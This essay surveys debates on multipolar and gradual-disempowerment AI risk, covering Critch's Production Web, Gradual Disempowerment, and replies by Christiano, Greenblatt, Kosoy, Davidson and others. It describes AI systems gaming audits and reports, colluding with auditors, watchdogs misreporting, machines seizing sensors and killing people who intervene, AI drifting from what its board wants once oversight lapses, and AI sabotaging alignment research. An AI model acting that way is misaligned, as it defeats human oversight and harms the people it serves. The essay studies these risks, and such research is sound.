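Critch offers two explanations of the ending. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none bearing the main responsibility. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to outproduce competitors gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and then from existing. He thinks both can be true, just as a chemist and a biologist can both be right about the same human body.

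The two readings suggest different remedies. If the agents are the problem, we should make sure that all of them have a strong enough preference against pushing people aside. If the process is the problem, we should reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with each other. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He admits that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the companies in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

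Suppose that ten companies compete and nine install AI systems that protect human interests but are somewhat slower. If the difference in speed is large enough to matter, the tenth company will grow at the expense of the others until most of the industry is unsafe. A rule that binds all ten would prevent this, because obeying it would not put any company at a disadvantage.

In the Production Web, competition acts as a control loop, meaning that it brings production back on course after a disturbance. A thermostat does the same for a room's temperature by turning on the heating when the room gets too cold, whatever let the cold in. A company that slows down to keep people involved loses business to faster ones, and production speeds up again. Someone who has identified this loop can predict that companies will automate the handling of money, even if it is unclear whether new currencies will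 replace the banks or the banks will automate themselves.

Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with its own aims. The comparison with a thermostat is also limited, because anyone in the room can turn a thermostat down. Treaties and regulation are the closest equivalent for competition, and in version 1c no country can reduce competition on its own.

### Why people might loosen their own control

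As written, the systems in the Production Web are not perfectly aligned. The companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for productive business. In the discussion under his post, Critch explained how a very similar outcome could occur with AI systems that were highly but not perfectly aligned.

He imagined a company whose AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings improve its decisions but slow the company down, and rivals pull ahead. The board then tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop giving their AIs this freedom, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may be an obstacle to one.

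This is a coordination problem, and at each step the AI does as the board asks. Critch calls the outcome a bargaining failure, meaning the parties missed a deal they all would have preferred. He thinks companies will find it easier to reach deals on simple objectives, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Christiano replied that a system that drifts so far from what its board really wants is plainly misaligned, and this became the main objection to Critch's argument.

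Critch told a similar story about two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency develops within the first culture. The change is too subtle for leaders on either side to meet and regulate it, but it makes the first culture more productive and eventually a threat to the second. By then the first culture's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, and the second culture lets a similar one develop to keep up. The technology is aligned with the members of these subcultures, but they may then lose control of their own existence too, through carelessness or even by choice.

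In that 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance of such a race to the bottom this century at 10 percent or more. In this race, two or more cultures would each steadily reduce both their control over their technology and the safety of what it did, until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3 percent at most.

Both numbers were well below what he would have said about three years earlier. He credited the drop to computer scientists becoming more willing to discuss the harms of their work and to governments pressing to regulate the industry. He gave the numbers as prices at which he would bet, based on personal judgement rather than a model.

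### Earlier and later versions of the argument

Others raised this worry before Critch. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the name "Moloch" for the pressure, exerted by no one in particular, that perpetuates a system everyone hates. In 2016 he described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving human values. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote about structural risks, which arise from the relationships between parties, such as distrust between rivals. Critch emphasised the control loops that keep such processes going and the fact that different agents can carry out the same steps.

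A short 2020 piece by Katja Grace describes a scenario that is also close to the Production Web. Bob has an AI system that makes his business thrive by sacrificing future or distant resources that he neither owns nor cares about. The AI's strange values shape the rest of the future. Grace did not think we could neatly call this either misuse by Bob or misalignment of the AI, because it took both.

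*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) included the argument in a general taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the best-known textbook on AI. He and Critch observed that most papers on existential risk had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They agreed that this was a real problem but denied that it was the only source of extinction risk. In their version of the Production Web, companies automate internally to move faster, and they prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals also close faster. Once these pressures create a closed loop of automated companies trading with one another, the companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Critch and Russell said that regulators would need foresight and coordination to prevent this.

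By 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. He described "industrial dehumanization", in which companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without people. He gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth this way and die out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. He placed most of that danger in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s, perhaps from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. This estimate covers more causes of extinction than the race between cultures he described in 2021, so it is not quite comparable to his earlier figure of "at least 10" percent, but the increase is large.

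In another discussion, Critch put about the same probability on extinction caused by interactions among AI systems some years after developers had made each one "safe". He said he did not know how humanity could avoid this, but his best guess was a worldwide system of rules or norms for the use of computing power.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) extended the argument from companies to society as a whole. Krueger, who had written with Critch in 2020, was one of its six authors. A version appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

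Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" to mean the degree to which economies, cultures and states give people what they want. The table below uses plainer words for this second meaning. It lists the six claims in their argument and shows whether each requires an AI system to disobey its stakeholder.

| Claim | Does it require disobedience? |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to | No |
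| 2. People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought | No |
| 3. The less these systems need people, the weaker both kinds of influence become | No |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively | No, if a stakeholder wants the rewards |
| 5. Losses of influence in one system speed up losses in the others | No |
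| 6. People could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps the means to survive | Perhaps, if nobody at all is to keep control |

The second claim is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have simply by being needed matters more than the more visible influence they have through elections and boycotts. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it.

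Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of it for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and the buyers can afford it because they are paid for their own work. If AI does the work, the money will by default stop going to workers, and companies will lose much of their reason to make what workers want.

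Firms would have several reasons to replace people with AI besides the quality of the AI. Companies that keep strict human oversight make decisions more slowly than those that don't. Firms can copy a trained system cheaply but must train each new employee for years. Governments impose minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions on human work and very little on AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them will train for it, which makes employers need AI even more.

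Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment could look like a golden age, in which the economy grows quickly and people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Wages may not give much warning, since in Kulveit and colleagues' simple model they rise for a while before they collapse.

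Owning capital may not protect people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This seems a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment, because many of the landowners remained very comfortable.

### Culture and the state

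Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas, customs and stories competing to spread. These have so far needed human hosts, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. AI systems can increasingly create, select and pass on cultural material by themselves, which could remove that limit. They could also speed up the competition until people no longer have time to learn which ideas are dangerous.

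A small real example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and this material went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, and Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating. Its spread is evidence that AI characters can pass from one model to another through human culture, but not that they could spread without people.

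Governments depend on workers, soldiers and officials. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. If AI provided the revenue, the security forces and the administration, a government could do without all of these people. It might also predict protests and stop them before they began, so citizens would lose revolution as a last resort.

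The closest existing cases are rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state provides generous services but gives citizens little political power, so these two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which shows that a government that depends less on its taxpayers need not abandon them. However, Norway still depends on its people as soldiers, officials and workers.

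Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can do harm, even though they might also let the systems correct each other, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

Even a well-meant correction can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate economic problem. But citizens would then depend on the government's goodwill for their living, and the government would have less reason to look after them because it would no longer need them for revenue.

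This can all happen without any AI system disobeying. One firm's AI might cut staff because the owners want higher profits, another firm's AI might lobby against regulation because it was told to, and a ministry's AI might replace clerks to save money. Kulveit and colleagues say society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its own local goals.

The sixth claim is harder to defend if every AI system faithfully serves a human owner, because the owners still have influence and the result looks more like a few people ruling the rest than like humanity losing control. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways humanity could lose control anyway. Some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and owners might remain formally in charge while events became too fast and complicated for them to follow. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that this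 would happen if alignment worked well and required few resources, as Christiano did in his dispute with Critch.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies aimed more at institutions than at individual AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, for example by counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also propose limiting AI's role through regulation, taxes and social norms, and strengthening people's influence with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for their interests. They expect the limits to be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and countries that limit AI may fall behind the rest. For the long run, they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving people. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

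### Where the argument has gone since

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons who pledge their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of voters. People lose their economic and political power through ordinary markets and elections. But the scenario depends on people giving robots legal rights, which they could refuse to do.

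Disempowerment might also begin before AI can replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with other people who use AI assistants. A person with an assistant may win in the market by working faster, even if the work reflects human values less well than unaided work would. More and more of the economy and culture could then drift from what people value while a person was still involved in every task.

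*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human control starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as evidence that this has already begun, although how much those algorithms have changed politics is contested. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, humans could lose control of the economy, culture or the state first, much as either management or engineering could be automated first in the Production Web. If *Memetic Capture* is right, the order matters more than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, and protecting culture early might also protect the economy and the state.

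It is also unclear how permanent the loss of control would be. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition is useful because people routinely delegate decisions without danger as long as they can change the rules or take back the authority. Many of the trends that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remove people's meaningful influence long before they removed every realistic way to regain it. Pauses in AI progress might also give people time to recover, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that progress will continue without interruption.

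Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered a possible way out in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (January 2026), written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. She distinguishes unilateral domination, in which one party seizes humanity's ability to steer its future, from competitive erosion, in which that ability dissolves. She takes both seriously and thinks the path between them is narrow.

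Ammann suggests that the fear of erosion assumes goodness is a competitive handicap. If groups that spend resources on safety, beauty and human freedom always lose to groups that do not, those things will disappear without anyone wanting them to. She doubts that goodness is such a handicap, because honesty and respect make it easier to cooperate, and groups that cooperate well may outcompete groups that cannot.

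Ammann therefore wants coalitions of people and AI systems that can find and keep agreements which leave at least one party better off and none worse off. Such agreements can be hard to reach. To bring back their meetings with the AI chief executives, for example, Critch's boards would have to find out how risky it is to go without them, decide how much speed they would give up, agree on terms, and check that nobody cheats. Each step takes time and money, and a good agreement can fail because these outweigh the gains. She thinks AI could greatly reduce both by negotiating for people and verifying that others keep their promises.

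Such bargains would not make people equal, since those who start with more will usually end up with more. Ammann thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows quickly. If Alice starts with twice as much as Bob and both double their resources every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year before. This reasoning works for goods that can keep multiplying, but not for land or political influence, which are what people stand to lose in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

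For the plan to work, AI systems must also be aligned well enough to be trustworthy partners, and defence must be easy enough that a coalition does not use all its resources to protect itself. No one outside the coalition can have a decisive strategic advantage. Ammann assumes that takeoff will be gradual enough for people to build these arrangements in time, and accepts that her plan may not help much if takeoff is fast.

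## The case that aligning each system with its user removes most of the danger

Ammann's plan works only if people have AI systems they can trust. Christiano thinks having such systems would already remove most of the danger in Critch's stories.

Christiano does not think alignment would solve everything, and he accepts that AI may create existential risks other than misalignment. In an interview, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation (Filan and Christiano, 2021). That figure includes the chance that alignment succeeds. If it failed completely, he would expect to lose nearly all of the future's value. In response to Critch, he claims only that the Production Web would not kill anyone if every AI system really tried to do what its own user wanted.

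### Christiano's questions about the aligned firm

In Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, each company roughly maximises production in its industry. Christiano argued in the discussion under the post that shareholders want to stay alive and have money they can spend, and do not want production for its own sake. If the AI running a company wants what its shareholders want, it is hard to see why it would keep producing until they suffocate.

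Christiano agreed that competition would lead an aligned firm to automate everything, trade with other automated firms, produce about as efficiently as it could and reinvest most of what it earned. But competition doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds in the end. It rewards firms that produce a lot, whether they value production in itself or only as a way to make their shareholders rich.

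He then asked Critch for a concrete decision at each point where the story goes wrong:

- When the board can no longer tell whether the company is serving people or appeasing them, why doesn't the AI chief executive sit down with the board and explain the problem?
- When the company stops benefiting people, what exactly does the chief executive decide? If it has handed over to an unaligned successor, that is an alignment failure. If it is afraid of losing to competitors, why can't it build up resources just as they do and still let shareholders decide how to use them?
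- When food and oxygen run short, the companies still manage to build factories and supply electricity. Why does no company's AI put the same effort into keeping its shareholders alive?

Another participant objected that companies do not serve their shareholders even now. They try to raise the share price, and a company can do that by polluting the town where its shareholders live or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. This is a serious problem if developers align AI with the share price, but less so if they align it with the shareholders themselves, who would presumably object to the pollution.

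Critch first answered with the story of the boards that tell their AI chief executives to stop checking in. When pressed further, he suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. He drew on the writer Wei Dai's view that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily than groups with mixed ones.

Christiano asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have widget industries. American firms that gave their methods to Chinese firms would lose out to American firms that charged for them, and charging would also be better for the United States. Critch replied that two highly automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but their shareholders would want that deal too, so the example does not show how the industries would come to overwhelm their own countries.

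The two men agreed on more than the length of the exchange suggests:

- People would handle almost any threat better if they reached mutually beneficial deals more often.
- AI could make such deals easier or harder, so some technical work on cooperation is worthwhile.
- An aligned AI system is not automatically good at bargaining.
- Competition pushes firms to produce and invest as much as they can.
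- In the long run, keeping humanity alive would cost very little.

Christiano thought that reasonably well-aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. He therefore expected more from studying existing institutions than from training AI systems together or designing algorithms for group decisions. Critch thought Christiano underrated the technical work, and cited blockchains as a technical idea that has already changed how people cooperate.

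### A story in which every machine is misaligned

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish his own failure story in 2021. The world in it looks much like the Production Web, but the disaster has a different cause.

AI systems run factories and construction sites, invest money, and design weapons and other AI systems. Before long people cannot judge the systems' plans, so they judge results, such as whether a company pays its shareholders, whether cities stay safe in war games, and whether the numbers in their bank accounts go up. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives some reasons why the world might become so hard to follow. AI systems will have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, they will think quickly, and there will be a great many of them. Today, people usually have to understand a new field before they can put AI to work in it, but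 AI may take over this step as well.

In one early accident, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy can fake messages from it that make everything look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light months later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites. Each fix teaches the systems to produce results that will still look good later, without giving them the goal of producing results that are good.

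For a while this works very well. People are healthier and better educated, and many live in beautiful new homes. Criminals could use drones to kidnap and extort, so cities build automated defences, and governments set up a surveillance system that keeps people safe, though nobody understands it. Some people are frightened and want to stop, but any country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. AI watchdogs don't help, because some always report that all is well and others always report a danger they cannot demonstrate.

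Eventually the machines take control of the sensors. They hack the cameras, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news, so by their own measure everything is now going perfectly. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

For this story, Christiano assumed that alignment would be somewhat harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected. He did not offer it as a forecast. He guessed that such a transition would take 3 to 30 years, and the story is set near the fast end. More time would give people a better chance of solving the problem.

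When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that they all were, because each one searches for plans that people will approve of in hindsight and gets what it is looking for. No system is trying to help people but failing because of what the others do. Aligned watchdogs, for instance, would have explained how the sensors were likely to fail and which policies might prevent it.

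### What counts as aligned

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no matter when it is a matter of degree. He warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were exactly 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). So if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what people care about, nothing might be left at the end.

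This calculation assumes that the losses compound and that nobody repairs them. An AI system that was slightly wrong about what its user wanted but accepted correction might become better aligned over time. Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to perfect alignment might be drawn towards it. But he doubted that many would start close enough, and thought that how close they needed to be would depend on what other parties were demanding.

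Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and probably too messy to capture in a single number. But he argued that the systems in the Production Web would score very badly, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and do not care. He said the same of the chief executive that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board wants. Someone who takes your belongings and returns them only because you check every day is not on your side, even if they have behaved well at every check.

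When the check-ins stop, the AI might not know what the board wants, or it might not care. Critch's chief executive warns the board to expect decisions that suit them less well, which sounds like ignorance. But ignorance alone would not lead to extinction. Although a chief executive that has not met its board for a year might build the wrong factory, it would still know that the board members want drinking water. Christiano seems to be right on this point, and Critch needs another reason why the AI would let them die.

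One participant suggested such a reason, using the example of two systems whose values are nine parts human values and one part control of resources. If training has taught each system to play its best response to the other, and the only stable outcome is a ruthless fight for resources, they might make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned. The participant also saw two problems with the example. A system that plans by predicting what people would approve of would not choose to fight in this way, and systems that are bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

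The definition matters because Critch argues that industry will pay for alignment anyway. If the AI chief executive that skips its check-ins is mostly aligned, companies may well solve alignment on their own and leave coordination as the neglected problem. If it is badly misaligned, some of the richest companies in the world would have tried to align their systems and failed, and more alignment research could have helped. Christiano found it mysterious that Critch expected commercial incentives to solve alignment but told a story in which shareholders lose everything.

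Critch answered that companies will make AI reliable enough to protect their own competitive position, which is a lower standard than an economy would need to keep humanity alive. His view is much closer to Christiano's than either of them suggested. Christiano also believed that companies would stop paying for alignment too early, because people would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that pleased the board and passed its audits.

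The remaining question is partly how much work check-ins would take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that needed them would be only slightly misaligned, and an agreement among companies to keep doing them might be enough. If a check-in took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system would be much more misaligned. Another participant asked whether good institutions and constant vigilance could keep imperfect systems under control indefinitely. Critch thinks this can sometimes be more realistic than fixing the systems. Christiano's story describes a society that tries this and succeeds for years before it fails.

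### Asking aligned AI to design cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, also thought that the systems in Critch's stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense. But she tried to find the best argument behind the stories, one which assumes that making an AI system more aligned always makes it less capable. Systems that cannot cooperate would then give up alignment to survive competition, while systems that can make deals would agree to keep it. If so, researchers who worked out how to build cooperative AI could prevent a catastrophe.

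Kosoy saw some merit in this, but she noted that someone with an aligned AI system could ask it to design a cooperative one. Uncooperative systems would even have a reason to change themselves if they saw a small chance that others would do the same. Critch's boards, for example, could tell their chief executives that they would all prefer to slow down, and the chief executives could draft an agreement and work out how to enforce it. Kosoy thought the problem of cooperation could plausibly be reduced to single/single alignment, but she wanted more research before anyone relied on this.

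Her argument holds only if AI systems become good at designing cooperation before competition between them does lasting damage. One participant in the 2025 debate suggested that they might not, because companies will build what sells. A system might be superhuman at running a factory but poor at research into slow social problems, which are hard to learn from training data.

Kosoy also described a harder case, in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI that is already in use. Aligned systems would then fall behind if they gave up more than a little capability for safety. She suspected that they could not keep up without giving up some, and that they would need a significant head start. Arranging that head start might itself take a good deal of coordination between people.

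### Where an extra researcher helps most

Rohin Shah found the two failure stories quite similar, although Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that solving either problem, or even making it much less severe, would make both stories unconvincing, and Critch agreed.

If a disaster requires both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, asking which is the real cause makes little sense, but we can still ask which is easier to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment fails with a probability of 40 percent, coordination fails with a probability of 50 percent, and the two are independent. The risk of disaster is then 20 percent. Cutting the probability of alignment failure to 30 percent would reduce the risk to 15 percent, and cutting the probability of coordination failure to 40 percent would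 reduce it to 16 percent. Which problem to work on therefore depends mostly on how far researchers can reduce each probability.

But the two failures are probably not independent. Governments with honest AI advisers might find it easier to make treaties, and a treaty that slowed AI development would give researchers more time for alignment.

Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would currently do more good in alignment, but he thought this mattered less than which subject interested the person more. Critch was delighted by the second point. He wanted newcomers to consider coordination, because nearly everyone worried about existential risk was working on alignment, but he said he was not asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields.

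Christiano disagreed that the size of the AI industry made alignment a poor choice for newcomers. Few people were working on it at the time, so each one made a large difference. If companies later spent heavily on alignment, they would need trained people and early results, because a field is hard to expand quickly. AI might also advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute. These are good reasons to start early, but most of them apply to coordination as well. The exception is his doubt about the particular methods Critch favoured, such as training AI systems together, and neither man had much evidence about those.

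### Advisers, representatives and votes

The argument resumed in 2025 over *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt argued that the process the paper describes would no longer be an existential risk if people solved single/single alignment.

Greenblatt's main reason was that before people reorganised a company or a government around AI, they could ask an AI system what would happen. If it predicted that they would lose all their power, they would do something else. Krueger, who had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that a company that waited for people to make thoughtful decisions would not survive, because its competitors' AI could simulate a whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt replied that he did not expect people to approve every decision. The AI could decide everything, as long as its owner sometimes asked whether the arrangement was still a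 good idea.

Greenblatt also expects people to have AI representatives that look after their interests, and to keep formal control of organisations. Companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who would not benefit from dying or losing power and can vote against changes that would lead to either. If a few organisations still escaped human control, everyone else could use the courts against them.

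None of this requires people to coordinate. A developer who rushes may gain at everyone else's expense, but a shareholder who gives up her vote loses something herself. Greenblatt therefore thinks ordinary selfishness would be enough to keep some people in power.

Greenblatt doubts that everyone, including the people who run the strongest organisations, would lose power. But the "some people" who keep it might be very few, and he does not think the typical person should find his argument reassuring. He worries that small groups could use obedient AI to seize power and deceive everyone else. He also finds it quite plausible that conflict during the transition to superintelligence could kill more than half of humanity, even without misalignment.

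### Whether AI would serve people or institutions

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that most AI systems will not belong to individuals. Companies and governments will develop and run them, and align them with their own interests. If those institutions care less about people than they appear to, perfectly obedient AI could help them disempower people.

Greenblatt assumes that the people at the top control their institutions, but Kulveit thinks the institutions largely control them. Prime ministers and chief executives pursue some of their own aims, but also spend much of their time keeping the state powerful or the company growing, and the institution rewards them with money and status. He thinks this happens mostly without their noticing. A leader who has come to see the world in terms of the institution's interests may not ask an AI adviser the right question.

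The AI adviser may also not be free to answer. Kulveit imagines an AI system that politely tells you that you are losing power and that only a massive reform of the government would help. It cannot tell you how to bring this about, because that would be against the law and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it offers you mental health advice instead.

When the single stakeholder is an institution, a system can be perfectly aligned with it and still serve no actual person. Greenblatt accepted that people would be in trouble if they aligned all AI with, say, the mission of a non-profit organisation. But he thought people with power would be too shrewd to do this, because they would be giving away their own power.

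Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in setting them and cannot spend the money as he likes. Another participant replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. This history looks more like a violent takeover followed by prudent surrenders than a slow process nobody noticed. But the same participant conceded that writers had persuaded some rulers to give up power, and AI systems could be very persuasive writers.

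### The cost of being sure

Krueger objected instead that even if researchers solved alignment, people would still have to check whether a given system was aligned, which he expects to remain extremely expensive. Trusting a system without checking would be irresponsible, even if the system happened to be perfect. Companies that skipped the checks would move faster than those that did them.

He also doubted that an aligned system would always prevent its user from taking a terrible risk. It might offer to build a successor that would probably win the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and the user might say yes. The system would have been honest and done what its user wanted. If each successor made the same offer and the user always accepted, the chance that the seventh was aligned would be about 48 percent (0.9 to the seventh power).

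Greenblatt agreed that people might face an alignment tax, meaning the money, speed or capability they give up by using an aligned system instead of a less aligned one. But he thought a careful group could absorb most of it once, during a short delay, whereas Krueger expected it to continue forever. If Krueger is right, the careful group falls further behind every year. In either case, the danger in his example is that the successor will not be aligned, so the example requires a failure of both alignment and coordination, like the two stories that Shah compared.

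### Misalignment, or a few people in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argued that in every convincing version of the gradual disempowerment story, either the AI systems are misaligned or a small number of people end up with most of the power. He could imagine every human losing power even after researchers had solved alignment, but he guessed that this was about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

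He began with the economy, arguing that even if AI took all the jobs, people would by default still own the capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down until they only covered running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people would depend more and more on the state's goodwill. David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, added that someone with a job can live on her wages if she loses her savings, but someone with only savings may starve if she loses them. Both replies explain how ordinary people could become poor and powerless, but not how the people who control the state could.

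Davidson also argued that slightly misaligned AI might not last long. The process in *Gradual Disempowerment* takes years, and in that time people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to help, each generation would help align the next. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He admitted that some systems might fall in between, neither seeking power nor helping much with alignment.

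Krueger thought leaders could lose control without being deceived. They might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it likes. As more of them accepted, the rest would have to do the same to keep up. Davidson asked why leaders with aligned AI could not hand over to a system that would keep representing their interests. Krueger's bargain seems to require either misaligned AI or leaders who do not care what happens after the hundred years.

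The old disagreement about what "aligned" means also came up again. Kulveit said his argument holds if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He conceded that his argument fails if an aligned system is one that does what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Davidson said even the first, weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

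Davidson then tried to make the strongest case he could against his own view. In this scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but find that customers prefer to be flattered. Truthful systems also say awkward things about the companies that make them, so the companies stop selling them and persuade themselves that their products are honest enough. Governments want AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. People can still ask AI for advice, as Greenblatt expects, but they don't get the warning they need. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it fairly unlikely, for two reasons. AI has to be truthful about things that people can check, and this might carry over to things they can't. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful system for themselves.

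## The case that well-aligned systems could still go to war

Greenblatt's shareholder can rely on her AI adviser because they are on the same side. Rival governments with equally honest advisers are still rivals, and they may fail to settle a dispute that would ruin both. Christiano's view that aligned systems would face much the same coordination problems as people is not very reassuring, since people have often gone to war.

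Much of the work on this danger comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. It is especially concerned about agents that cause suffering deliberately, for example by carrying out a threat. But it thinks more cooperative AI would be valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future.

### Three claims about bargaining failure

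Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, made three claims, with a reason for each.

He claimed that bargaining failure between AI systems is a distinct existential risk. It comes from how several powerful systems interact, so it could not happen in a world with only one. He imagined a standoff like the Cold War, with weapons that might be far worse than nuclear ones.

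Torges also claimed that alignment does not remove this risk. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to a global nuclear war, yet they came close to one. Torges does not think that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would have been sure to avoid it either. There may be many reasonable deals, and two parties cannot work out which one to pick just by being clever.

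Finally, he claimed that people cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems. By the time the systems are capable enough to work on it, their training may already have determined how they bargain. And if the systems disagree about what makes a deal fair, they will have to bargain over that too.

### Why two parties fight when a deal exists

War destroys lives and resources, so there is usually some agreement both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway, and Torges draws on his answer.

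Suppose that countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, that A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Private information can make this range disappear. If A has a secret weapon and knows that its real chance of winning is 90 percent, it expects 80 from a war. B knows nothing about the weapon and still expects 30. Together they want at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide. A could reveal the weapon, but then B might build a defence against it. If A just says it is stronger than it looks, B has no reason to believe it, because a weak country would say the same. A country's resolve, meaning how much it will suffer before it gives in, is even harder to prove.

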